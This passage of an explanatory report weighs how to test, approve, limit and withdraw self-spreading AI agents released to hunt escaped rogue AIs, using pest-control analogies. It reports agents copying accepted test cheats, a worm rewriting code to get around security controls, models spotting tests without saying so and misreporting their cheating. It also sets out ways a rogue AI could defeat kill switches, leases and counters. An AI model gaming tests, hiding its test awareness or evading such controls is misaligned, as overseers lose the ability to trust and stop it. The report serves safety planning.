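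| A record with a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A record with a cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |
| An unlabeled cheat and a warning from an honest teammate | 20% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |

The figures come from several experiments, so small differences between rows may not mean much. But Vaid also showed agents the same cheat and changed only its label, and agents copied it far more often when the record marked it as accepted. Adding a line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Agents therefore seem to have treated the label partly as permission. Most still copied the cheat when told of the audit, so they probably also learned from the cheat itself how to pass the test.

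Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code from six neighbors, with no labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, only 12% were cheating after three rounds.

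These results suggest that when defenders learn from a shared record, an automatic check that wrongly accepts one harmful removal could lead many of them to repeat it. Rejecting the removal later would help only partly, because the other defenders would already have seen how it was done. A rogue AI that had captured a defender might plant the first example.

However, Vaid tested only programming problems with a faulty test, and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. None of the agents hunted other programs or copied themselves. The habit did not always last. When agents continued in the same conversation, those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the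 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

A new copy of a defender might therefore lose a bad habit if it started with only brief notes, but keep it if it inherited its parent's full working memory. The choice of model also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats much more often than GPT-5.5 did, so good behavior in one set of tests may not carry over to another.

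### Owners who keep a defender running

A defender could also stay in operation after the emergency because people want to keep it. This requires only that somebody still benefits from it and that the people it harms cannot shut it down.

People have often kept using control organisms after the risks became visible, or put them to new uses. Suppliers started selling harlequins in Europe seven years after the species had established itself in the wild in North America. On Nevis, people used the cactus moth against native plants because cattle owners wanted fewer cacti. Some landowners apparently remained interested in the tamarisk beetles after the tamarisk program ended. USDA APHIS's *Moving Tamarisk Leaf Beetles* asks landowners who are considering bringing the beetles onto their property not to.

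The owner of an AI defender, who could rarely prove that the last rogue copy was gone and not just hidden, would have another reason to delay shutting the defender down. The owner could always argue for keeping it running another month. That might be right early on, when many copies could still be hiding, but the owner could make the same argument years later.

An owner could also have less defensible reasons to keep a defender running. A security company might earn money from it, and a government might value a program that already had access to millions of foreign computers. Neither would need to change the defender's code, so it would still pass checks that each copy was exact and obeyed its owner. The people whose machines it occupied would have no say in when it ended unless the terms of the release gave them one.

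## Ways to make a release end

Ending a release can mean stopping the defender, removing it from the machines it occupies, or undoing what it did. People call all three reversibility, but an owner can achieve one without the others. When BrickerBot's author shut it down, the attacks stopped, but the devices it had wrecked stayed broken.

A defender can in principle be stopped if every copy either receives an order to stop or runs out of something it needs. The copies can also delete themselves, or someone can erase the machines they run on, but the owner could rarely prove that none were left.

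People can undo only some of what a defender does. If it stores suspect programs instead of deleting them, people can restore a lawful agent that it removed by mistake. The defender could encrypt the stored files so that only its owner could open them, which would make it harder for a rogue AI to restore its own copies. The defender should also send its owner a record of each change before it deletes itself, or the record will be lost. Even with these measures, people can't recover the hours a hospital lost in an outage or erase what escaped copies have learned about the defender.

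### Sterile insects and other temporary releases

In the sterile insect technique, workers breed a pest in a factory, sterilize it, usually with radiation, and release it to mate with wild insects. Wild females that mate with sterile males have few or no offspring. *Sex or poison?*, a review of genetic pest control, explains that the releases have to be large and frequent because sterile males must greatly outnumber wild ones and do not live long. One big advantage over hunting is that the ratio of sterile to wild males rises as the pest becomes rarer.

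The technique's greatest success was against the New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals. Females mate only once, so a female that mates with a sterile male leaves no young. When the fly appeared in the Florida Keys in 2016, it infested 13 islands and caused one case on the mainland. Workers began releasing sterile flies that October, released about 188 million in all, and declared the pest eradicated on March 23, 2017, according to Skoda et al. The flies live for about three weeks, so the sterile ones soon disappeared too.

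The protection also disappears when releases stop or are too small. The United States had 473 confirmed screwworm cases in 1971 and nearly 100,000 in 1972, according to KSL's *A billion flies are now in the screwworm fight* (2026). Gutierrez cites an account in which the population began to grow in a wet autumn even though the program was releasing about 135 million sterile flies a week.

After the program succeeded, its managers closed the old factories. In 2023 the fly broke through the barrier zone in Panama and spread north, and it reached the United States in June 2026. The US agriculture secretary said beating it back would take 400 to 500 million sterile flies a week, at a time when the only factory in the hemisphere was making 100 million. A second factory opened in Mexico that month. In late November, Davies (2026) reported in *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* that a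 shortage of sterile flies was still hampering the response. Owners of temporary AI defenders would likewise have to keep the ability to launch more after an outbreak seemed over.

Sterilization can also fail, so that a program releases the pest it is fighting. An accident at a factory in Tuxtla Gutiérrez, Mexico, led to the release of fertile screwworm flies near the factory, across the barrier zone in Panama and in parts of Jamaica, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In 1981 the head of California's program against the Mediterranean fruit fly blamed the pest's rapid spread mainly on one canister of more than 50,000 flies from Peru that nobody had irradiated, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Sterile' Medflies blamed for California infestation* (1981).

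Some sterile organisms live a long time. Grass carp eat water weeds, and fish farmers can make them sterile by treating the eggs so that the young have three sets of chromosomes instead of two. These triploid carp cannot found a population, but each may live for ten years or more and go on eating plants that people wanted to keep. An AI defender that could not copy itself might also run for years if nothing stopped it.

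Other releases end with the season. A wasp from India that kills Mexican bean beetles cannot survive winter in the northeastern United States, so people release it again each summer. This method needs no sterilization, but it can fail if the conditions that limit the control organism change or if the organism adapts to them. The tamarisk beetles, for example, adapted and spread south.

### Genes designed to disappear

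Genetic engineers can make an organism depend on something that people supply. *SIT 2.0* describes screwworms with an added gene that makes a protein only in females. The protein switches its own gene on more strongly, until it kills the fly. The antibiotic tetracycline blocks the protein's effect, so breeders can keep females alive by putting tetracycline in their food, and leave it out when they want only males for release. The dependence would be weaker if larvae in the wild could get tetracycline, for example from livestock treated with it.

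A daisy-chain gene drive is meant to spread for a while and then die out. A gene drive is a genetic element that an organism passes to more than the usual half of its offspring, so it can spread even if it does the organism some harm. *Daisy-chain gene drives for the alteration of local populations* proposes splitting the drive into a series of elements. In a chain of three, C makes B spread, and B makes A spread. Nothing makes C spread, so natural selection gradually removes it. Without C to drive it, B is removed next, and finally A.

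This design remains largely experimental. *Experimental demonstration of daisy chain gene drive* (2025) reports two versions built in fruit flies. Both worked moderately well when researchers crossed individual flies, but neither spread in caged populations because they harmed the flies more than expected. In the paper's models, a single release could eliminate a population, but only if the drive worked very well and the release was large. Elimination was harder still when the model included distance between insects.

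A gene drive designed to persist can fail without disappearing. In simulations in *PesTwin* (2026), a self-sustaining drive spread through almost an entire malaria mosquito population and sharply reduced its size. Resistance then built up and the drive declined, but it leveled off before disappearing. An AI defender could similarly keep running long after it stopped being useful.

Even after a gene drive disappears, people may disagree about whether nature is back to normal. MIT Media Lab's *Daisy drive* describes a way to replace an unwanted engineered gene and then let natural selection remove the replacement too. It argues that removing the replacement makes no ecological difference, but that many people care about restoring the original DNA. Owners of machines might likewise want a defender's leftover files removed, even if the files are harmless.

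### Copies per defender

A self-spreading defender will die out without anyone ordering it to stop if each copy makes, on average, fewer than one further copy. This average, *R*, is the same quantity as *np* for an escaped AI population. If people release one defender, it makes an average of *R* copies, those make *R*², and so on. The average total, including the original, is 1 + *R* + *R*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *R*) when *R* is below 1.

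So if people release 1,000 defenders and *R* is 0.9, there will be 10,000 in total. If *R* is 1.1, the population will keep growing until a shortage of machines or some outside action stops it.

| *R* | Total defenders from 1,000 released | New defenders in generation 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10,000 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 20,000 | 77 |
| 0.99 | 100,000 | 605 |
| 1.01 | No limit | 1,645 |
| 1.10 | No limit | 117,391 |

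An owner could easily mistake one of these cases for another. Suppose each defender tries to enter 30 machines and succeeds 3% of the time, so that *R* is 0.9. If the true success rate is 3.7%, *R* is 1.1. An owner who saw 30 successes in 1,000 test attempts could be 95% confident only that the rate was between about 2.1% and 4.3%, so *R* could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.3. The owner would also have trouble telling the cases apart in the first few generations after release, since 1,000 defenders would produce about 900 copies in one case and 1,100 in the other, and the owner might not be able to count them all.

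A defender can also multiply in some networks even when its average *R* is below 1. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 defenders start in networks where *R* is 0.8, and 100 start in poorly maintained networks where it is 1.8. The average is still 0.9. But if copies stay in the kind of network where they started, the 100 will have about 35,700 descendants in the tenth generation alone.

An owner should therefore aim for an *R* far below 1, which gives up most of the benefit of self-copying. At an *R* of 0.5, each defender released leads to only two in total, counting itself, and the owner could get the same number by releasing twice as many defenders that cannot copy themselves.

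### Simulated worms with limited lifespans

Shingo Yamaguchi, a computer scientist at Yamaguchi University in Japan, has tested ways to end a release of white worms. *White-Hat Worm to Fight Malware and Its Evaluation by Agent-Oriented Petri Nets* (2020) describes a simulated worm based on Hajime, which kept Mirai out of household devices but stayed on them. The simulated worm could also displace Mirai from a device, and each copy destroyed itself after a set number of steps. The device then stayed immune until it restarted.

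The simulated network was a grid of 25 devices, with Mirai on 12 and the white worm on 5. Devices restarted either 7 or 11 steps after infection. The table gives the share of devices infected after 1,000 steps, averaged over 10,000 runs, when the white worm could always displace Mirai.

| Steps until restart | White worm's lifespan | Devices with Mirai | Devices with the white worm |
|---|---|---|---|
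| 7 | 1 step | 20.7% | 0.0% |
| 7 | 3 steps | 0.0% | 38.7% |
| 7 | 5 steps | 0.0% | 69.9% |
| 11 | 1 step | 25.8% | 0.0% |
| 11 | 3 steps | 0.6% | 2.9% |
| 11 | 5 steps | 0.0% | 37.0% |

White worms that lived for one step always died out, but sometimes before they had eliminated Mirai. Mirai would then have either died out or taken over nearly every device, so its average of 20.7% probably means that it took over in about one run in five. White worms that lived for five steps eliminated Mirai but did not die out afterwards. A limited lifespan does not end a population if its members copy themselves before they die, so Welchia's fixed expiry date was a stronger limit.

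One setting, a lifespan of three steps with a restart after 11, came close to removing both worms. The longer immunity probably left the white worms too few devices to infect. But this result depended on Mirai being easy to displace. When the white worm could displace it only half the time, Mirai ended up on 32.3% of devices. An escaped AI that secured its machines would be harder to displace than Mirai, so the defenders hunting it would need longer lifespans, which would make them more likely to persist.

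*Botnet Defense System* (Yamaguchi, 2022) added an order to withdraw. The network now had 100 devices, with malicious worms starting on 20 and white worms on 10. The owner could reach only some devices directly, but white worms on neighboring devices could relay messages. After 10,000 steps, the owner ordered all the white worms to destroy themselves.

Yamaguchi tried two layouts, running each setting 1,000 times. The first had a central network of 36 devices that the owner could reach and four outer networks of 16 devices each that it could not. A single connection joined each outer network to the center. The second was a plain grid in which the owner could reach 10 to 30 randomly chosen devices. The figures for the grid are from the runs with 10 reachable devices.

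| Layout | White worm's lifespan | Malicious worms left | White worms before the order | White worms after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center and outer networks | 3 steps | 67.4 | 16.8 | 3.1 |
| Center and outer networks | 4 steps | 2.8 | 73.3 | 10.4 |
| Center and outer networks | 5 steps | 0.0 | 84.5 | 8.2 |
| Grid | 3 steps | 5.0 | 72.5 | 1.2 |
| Grid | 4 steps | 0.0 | 87.2 | 0.5 |
| Grid | 5 steps | 0.0 | 90.8 | 0.2 |

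On the grid, where messages had many routes, withdrawal left white worms on less than 1% of devices if the worms were infectious enough, which is the result given in the paper's summary. In the other layout, 8 to 10% of devices still had white worms, because the withdrawal order could not reach copies that had lost their chain of neighbors back to the center. This layout is probably the better guide, because the internet has many networks joined to the rest by only a few connections.

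The counts were also taken immediately after the order. The white worms had grown from ten to about 85 before it, so the eight survivors could plausibly multiply again unless the owner repeated the order.

Later papers proposed ways to keep the population small. *Diffusion of White-Hat Botnet Using Lifespan with Controllable Ripple Effect* adjusted each worm's lifespan to how crowded the network was, which cut the number of white worms by around 80%. *On Resident Strategy for White-Hat Botnet in Botnet Defense System* set upper and lower limits on their number, so that a few could remain in case of another invasion. This strategy handled repeated invasions with about half as many white worms as the usual method. Yamaguchi has also built prototypes, including one on ten small devices, described on Yamaguchi's *Botnet Defense System* page. In the simulated withdrawals, the malicious worms did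 not try to block or forge the withdrawal order, which a rogue AI might do.

### Limits that work without contact

Some limits can work even when a defender has lost touch with its owner. The simplest is to build defenders that can't copy themselves, which makes *R* zero, as it is for a sterile fly. The owner then launches every defender and knows how many there are. However, this makes the defense slower and limits its reach, and a rogue AI could attack the few places that defenders come from.

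Removing the instructions for copying may not be enough, because a skilled hacking model that can access its own weights might work out how to copy itself. The owner should keep the weights out of the model's reach. The owner also needs to check each version before launch, since releasing one test version with copying switched on would be the equivalent of releasing the unsterilized flies from Peru.

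A cap on copies lets defenders spread but limits their number. Each defender could carry a counter, pass it on to its copies with one subtracted, and stop copying at zero, much as a daisy-chain gene drive runs out of links. If the counter starts at 10 and each defender may make two copies, releasing one defender produces at most 2,047 in total (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024). But the defenders may reach the cap before they finish the job, and a rogue AI could hasten this by setting up decoy machines for them to copy themselves onto. It could also capture a defender and reset its counter.

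A central register could replace the counter by issuing a numbered permit for each new copy. The owner would then know the exact total, but defenders would have to contact the register before copying themselves. If they could use permits offline, a captured defender could use the same permit many times.

A fixed expiry date needs no contact, only a clock. The owner has to choose the date before knowing how long the hunt will take, and if it comes too early, surviving copies of the rogue AI have time to recover. Anyone who captures a defender may be able to read the date, so a rogue AI could leave copies dormant until the date passed. On a machine it controlled, the rogue AI could also set the clock forward to switch a defender off, or back to keep a captured one running.

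### Leases, remote control and kill switches

A lease is a signed permission to run that lapses unless the owner renews it. If leases last 24 hours, the owner can end a release by doing nothing, and even copies out of contact will stop within a day if they still check their leases. Unlike an expiry date, a lease can be extended for as long as the hunt lasts.

Defenders must stay in contact with the issuer to renew their leases. A rogue AI could shut them down by blocking renewals, perhaps by flooding the issuer's servers with traffic. A longer lease makes this harder but lets unwanted defenders run for longer. If new copies inherit their parent's lease and the population doubles every 12 hours, it can quadruple during a one-day lease and grow about 16,000-fold during a one-week lease. Requiring a fresh lease for each new copy would prevent that growth, but defenders would need even more contact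 with the issuer.

The length of a lease should also depend on how often intruders steal leases, as one participant suggested in the March 2026 exchange about an immune system for the internet. A stolen lease is useful only until it expires, but a rogue AI with a stolen signing key could renew the leases of captured defenders indefinitely.

A stricter version of the same idea is to make the defenders depend on a computer the owner controls. Each defender is a small program that takes its instructions from a model in the owner's data center and can do little by itself. The owner can stop every program at once by switching off the model, but the programs also stop working if they lose their connection. A rogue AI could cut the connection or trace it back to the data center. It might also connect a captured program to its own model, just as a female screwworm might find the tetracycline it needs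 outside the factory.

A kill switch is an order for running defenders to stop. Defenders that lose contact keep running without it, so the switch hardly hinders the hunt, but it may also fail to end the release. Some copies may never receive the order, and others may have lost the instruction to obey it.

Digital signatures partly answer Vermeer's objection that a rogue AI could find a defender's kill switch and use it. The owner signs the stop order with a secret key, and each defender carries only a matching public key, which can check a signature but not make one. A rogue AI that took a defender apart would learn how the switch worked but would not get the key needed to sign an order. It could still look for a flaw in the code that checks signatures. It could also record a real order from one campaign and replay it in the next, unless each order named the campaign it was for.

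A rogue AI could also try to steal the secret key. This is a realistic threat, since OpenAI's agents stole and reused keys in July. Splitting the key among several organizations would make theft harder, but the owner would then need all or most of them to agree before stopping a defender that was doing damage. If the key were lost, a defender built to reject false orders from a rogue AI would also reject its owner's orders.

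Blocking a defender's credentials, as MuleSoft's product does, would not require the defender to obey. The company says the order "holds, even if the agent tries to evade it", according to Scribner. But blocking credentials would not stop a self-spreading hunter that got into machines by exploiting their flaws.

Defenders on a lease stop if they lose contact with their owner, while defenders that rely on a kill switch keep running. A lease is the better choice for most escapes, because an owner can launch new defenders more easily than recall old ones. The choice is harder with Vermeer's catastrophic rogue AI, which might be able to block renewals everywhere. A government facing it could reasonably want defenders that keep running without contact, even though those would be the hardest to stop afterwards.

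## Testing a defender and deciding on release

If nobody can be sure of stopping a defender after release, its developers have to find its faults before releasing it. Regulators have the same problem with insect releases, and have developed a routine for it over the past fifty years.

### How regulators clear a control organism

Researchers first keep the organism in quarantine, a sealed laboratory where they confirm its species and get rid of any parasites or diseases it carries. Then they choose the plants to test it on. In 1974, the entomologist A. J. Wapshere proposed starting with the target weed's closest relatives and working outward to more distant ones. Related plants tend to share the chemistry that an insect uses to recognize food, so the insect should stop attacking once the plants are distantly enough related to the weed. Researchers usually add crops and rare native plants,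 however distant they are from the weed.

In a no-choice test, researchers cage the insect with only a test plant to eat. In a choice test, they add the target weed. No-choice tests tend to exaggerate the danger because the insect may be starving. Choice tests tend to understate it because an insect may ignore a native plant only while its favorite food is available. The people who released the thistle weevil *Rhinocyllus* despite warning signs relied partly on its preference for the target weed.

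New Zealand's approval procedure is among the most thorough. Landcare Research's *Applications to release biocontrol agents* describes the steps:

1. The applicant consults Māori groups and other people whom the release might affect.
2. The applicant drafts an application with help from an adviser at the Environmental Protection Authority (EPA). It covers the weed, the control organism and their relationship to native species, along with the risks, costs and benefits.
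3. The EPA announces the application within 10 working days of formally receiving it, and the public then has 30 working days to comment.
4. The EPA reports on the risks and benefits, and an independent committee makes the decision, sometimes after a public hearing.
5. If the committee approves, the organism stays in containment until the Ministry for Primary Industries has evidence that it is the right species and carries no disease or other unwanted organisms.

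The EPA process has to finish within 100 working days, or about five months, unless the committee needs more information. Preparing the application can also take a long time, and Landcare Research notes that the applicant bears significant costs.

According to iBiocontrol's *What is Weed Biocontrol?*, confirming the results of a release can take one to three years. Authorities have also revoked approval for some organisms that were already established, such as the tamarisk beetles, but this does not remove them.

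### An equivalent for AI defenders

Developers could test a defender in a similar order, starting in a sealed network instead of a quarantine laboratory. They would fill the network with lawful agents, beginning with those most like the target. If the target were an escaped OpenClaw agent running on an open-weight model, the list might be:

- a copy of the same agent that a security researcher runs for study
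- another OpenClaw agent that uses the same model and works for an ordinary owner
- an agent that uses the same model with a different framework
- an agent on a different model that copies itself to new servers when demand rises
- ordinary software that installs itself on many machines, such as a backup tool

Developers should also include software that runs hospitals and power stations, however little it resembles the target, just as weed researchers include crops.

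One list may not be enough, because agents can resemble each other in their files, their model or their behavior, whereas plants have a single family tree. A defender that judges by behavior might spare the researcher's copy, which does very little, and delete the busy agent on a different model. Developers therefore need a separate ordering for each kind of evidence the defender uses. They should also agree on the lists with outside reviewers before testing begins, so they cannot pick easy cases. APHIS, the US agency that regulates plant pests, similarly asks weed researchers to submit their lists of proposed test plants early.

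Some trials should leave the target out, as a no-choice test does. Every agent in the network is then lawful, so the defender should remove nothing. These trials should run for weeks, in case the defender lowers its standard of evidence after finding nothing for a long time. Trials with the target present are still necessary, but good results in them would not excuse wrongful removals when the target is absent, because most of the machines a released defender examined would probably not contain a rogue AI.

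Other trials need a target that fights back. A team separate from the defender's developers should build it, so that it isn't based on their assumptions. The target should try to pass as a lawful agent, plant instructions in files that the defender will read, and capture a defender and reset its limits. The team should hold back some targets for a final round, because developers may tune a defender to the ones it has already faced.

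The last stage is to rehearse the withdrawal in a laboratory, where developers can inspect every disk and count the surviving copies, which they could not do after a release. Before sending the stop order, they should disconnect some machines, set a few clocks wrong and back up machines that hold a defender. After the order, they should wait until every lease has run out, reconnect the machines, restore the backups and count the copies again. Yamaguchi's simulations did not include this waiting period.

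### Containing the test

A realistic trial of a self-spreading defender would put two self-copying populations, the defender and its target, in the same laboratory. If either escaped, the test would cause the kind of emergency it was meant to prepare for. Something similar happened when a screwworm factory in Mexico released fertile flies instead of sterile ones.

The laboratory that Guan and colleagues built for their AI-driven worm is a useful model. They ran it inside virtual machines, which are simulated computers that a program called a hypervisor runs on a real one. They had not told the worm to improve its own code, but it sometimes rewrote that code after failing to break in or copy itself, and on some occasions this was to get around local security controls. The worm could have rewritten any safeguard inside the virtual machine in the same way. Guan and colleagues therefore adopted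 the rule that containment "must reside in a privilege domain the agent cannot reach", and enforced it from outside with four layers:

- A filter blocks all traffic leaving the virtual machines unless a rule allows it.
- A stand-in for the internet supplies only software that the researchers have already downloaded.
- Further blocks stop the laboratory's own servers from sending traffic out, so the worm can't use the stand-in as a relay.
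- A cryptographic check prevents anyone from accidentally starting the worm outside the laboratory.

Other software continuously checks these layers and repairs any that fail.

The precautions held, but the worm used a small model, and a hunter would need to be much better at finding flaws. The stand-in for the internet is an obvious place for it to look for them, since OpenAI's agents had turned a shared service for installing software into a message board. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test that the institute had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's test systems. The attempt set off an alarm and did no damage.

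Guan and colleagues recommend that independent experts review the containment separately from the science, with minimum requirements for isolation, monitoring and kill switches. For a self-spreading defender, physically disconnecting the laboratory from outside networks would also be sensible.

### Defenders that recognize a test

Caged insects behave differently from wild ones, but researchers know that no-choice tests tend to overstate the risk of a release. Tests of an AI defender could overstate or understate the risk, because the model may detect that it is being tested and change its behavior.

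Current models are good at recognizing tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use. Given a random test transcript and a random real one, the models rated the test transcript as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of three US companies did better than its predecessors. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of US models within a few months. A developer therefore could not avoid the problem by building a defender on a Chinese open-weight model.

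A defender that never mentions being tested may still have recognized the test, since models rarely disclose this. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found internal signals in six open-weight models that distinguished tests from ordinary conversations, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign of this awareness. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI's tests found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

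It is less clear how much this knowledge changes what models do. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% with one added line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single environment, and its author calls the findings very tentative.

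Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found a gap in the other direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its success rate, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved the rate substantially in opposite directions.

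Other studies disagree. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one in which adding or removing a model's written thoughts about being tested changed how often it acted covertly, and another in which similar changes had little or no effect on open-weight models' answers. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 shows that a test is hard to interpret when the direction of the effect is unknown. In 43% of the audit transcripts, a reviewing model judged that awareness of being tested had shaped one of Mythos's choices. But cheema (2026) writes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the report gives little indication of whether those choices became better or worse.

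A defender could easily guess the purpose of a trial in which every agent is lawful but many look suspicious. One remedy is to give it read-only access to real networks, with their owners' consent, and have it list what it would remove. If it flags many more lawful agents there than in the laboratory, the laboratory results are unreliable. Read-only trials can't show how the defender would behave once it could delete programs, or whether it would obey a real order to stop.

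Developers should judge a defender from records that it cannot edit, because its own account of its behavior is not reliable enough. Every model in AISI's analysis tried to cheat some of the time. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. A program that only compares file hashes would have none of these problems, which is a good reason to use one whenever it is enough.

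### What a clean test record proves

A defender that makes no mistakes in a few thousand trials could still do a great deal of harm after release. Suppose it examines 3,000 lawful agents and removes none. If its true error rate were 0.1%, it would have about a 5% chance of doing this well (0.999^3,000). So the developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is no higher than 0.1%. On 10 million machines with one lawful agent each, that rate would mean 10,000 wrongful removals, though the true number could be far lower.

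| Trials without a wrongful removal | Highest error rate at 95% confidence | Wrongful removals on 10 million machines |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |

An error rate of 0.01% seems to be the highest justifiable for permanent removal in most situations. Showing that a defender's rate is no higher than that would take about 30,000 trials without a mistake. If the defender made one mistake, the developer would need about 47,000 trials for the same confidence.

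Running many trials is feasible when each one is short. If examining an agent takes ten minutes, 100 sealed networks could complete 30,000 trials in about two days. Trials against a target that fights back would take much longer. The Toronto worm needed roughly five days to reach half of its small network, and each run lasted a week. At that pace, 100 networks would need 210 days to complete 3,000 runs.

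The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that the test agents are typical of those the defender will meet. If the 3,000 agents were 60 copies each of 50 products, and the defender treated all copies of a product alike, the developer would have only 50 independent trials. The defender could then be wrong about as many as 5.8% of products, even if the 50 were a random sample. The result would be even weaker evidence if the defender had recognized that it was being tested and behaved unusually well. The developer would also have to restart the count whenever it changed the defender's definition of the target.

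### Approval before an emergency

New Zealand's 100 working days are about 20 weeks. An escaped population that doubled every week would grow about a million-fold in that time, unless it ran out of machines first. Most of the testing and deliberation therefore has to happen before an escape.

In New Zealand, anyone who wants to release a new organism during an emergency must still apply to the EPA for approval, according to Environment Guide's *Emergency Situations*. The New Zealand Government's 2026 *Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Amendment Bill* would change the emergency rules to support preparation as well as response. It would also simplify the move from a conditional approval, which puts controls on a release, to one without controls.

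Regulators could approve AI defenders in a similar way, by approving one version in advance for a specified kind of target, with limits on where it could run, how many copies could exist and for how long. In an emergency, officials would have to decide only whether the escape fitted those terms and whether to use the defender. They would still need a short trial against a captured copy of the rogue AI, because the earlier tests would have used invented targets. If the defender failed that trial, a government facing a catastrophe might reasonably release it anyway, but it should not treat the earlier approval as evidence that the release was safe.

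Conditional approval would also let regulators expand a defender's powers gradually. At first it might only report suspected escaped AIs, then pause them until a host had checked them, and finally remove them from networks whose owners had agreed. Results from each stage would help regulators decide on the next. None of these stages requires the defender to copy itself. Regulators should decide whether to permit copying separately and last, because the owner might be unable to undo it.

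### Deciding who caused the attack

Officials might not know at first that they are dealing with an escaped AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, an exercise RAND used in 2025 to explore this problem. The 50 participants played senior officials advising the president. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND or other organizations.

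The exercise began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading around the world.

The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move forces to deter action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If the cause was a rogue AI, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. Some steps made sense in every case, including strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised.

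Players in all four runs wanted to counterattack once they knew AI agents were responsible, but they weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They asked for rules of engagement and a back channel to China, set up in advance. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread that far.

The four two-hour discussions show that officials under attack may want to strike back before they have a tested way to do it. In that situation, it would be easy to release whatever defender was available. The discussions cannot show which response would work, and RAND wrote the scenario to focus on a loss of control.

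Countries that a defender entered would also have trouble attributing it. A self-spreading hunter breaks into computers and copies itself, so another government could easily mistake it for the original attack or a second one. If the United States wrongly blamed a rogue AI for a Chinese operation and sent a hunter into Chinese networks, the intrusion could widen a conflict between the two countries. A back channel would let a government announce a release and share the public key that verifies its defenders' signatures, so other governments could recognize the defenders without learning how they find their targets.

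### Separate powers to approve, use and stop a defender

The people who want to release a control organism usually cannot approve the release themselves. New Zealand divides the work among the applicant, an independent committee and a ministry. In the United States, an advisory group from several agencies reviews proposals to release weed-eating insects and makes recommendations, but APHIS decides whether to approve them, according to UF/IFAS, the University of Florida's agricultural institute.

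A similar division would suit AI defenders. An independent body could approve a defender before any emergency, and the government could decide whether to release it. A third body should be able to end the release, since the defender's owner may be reluctant to do so.

Public comment would be harder to arrange for AI defenders than for insects, because a rogue AI could read the published application and learn how to avoid detection. Regulators could still invite comments on what the defender may remove, where it may go and how long it may run. Vetted reviewers could examine the detection methods in private. Guan and colleagues are working on a similar arrangement for researchers who want access to their worm.

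### Releases that cross borders

National approval works less well when the organism can leave the country. According to NAPPO, the regional plant protection organization, a petition to release an organism against weeds under the North American standard goes to the plant protection authority of the country where the release will happen. For organisms new to the US environment, NAPPO describes a process in which a Canadian committee reviews the petition and makes a recommendation, but the US agency APHIS makes the decision and can approve the release even if Canada objects.

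Mexico had no part in the decision to release the cactus moth on Nevis, but it had nearly fifty years to prepare before the moth arrived. A self-spreading AI defender could reach most of the world within days, so consulting only neighboring countries would make little sense.

A government could instead restrict its defender to countries that had agreed to admit it, much as a court's authority to remove malicious software stops at the border. A defender that worked remotely from a data center could keep to a list of approved machines. A self-spreading one would have to locate each machine before copying itself there, and an internet address is only a rough guide to location. Even if it located every machine correctly, it would leave the rogue AI untouched in every country that had refused, and copies could return from there.

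Agreements might also be slow to arrange. Most countries affected by PlugX did not join Sekoia's removal effort, even though it was simple. Governments would probably hesitate longer over a defender that chose its own methods, especially if a rival had built it.
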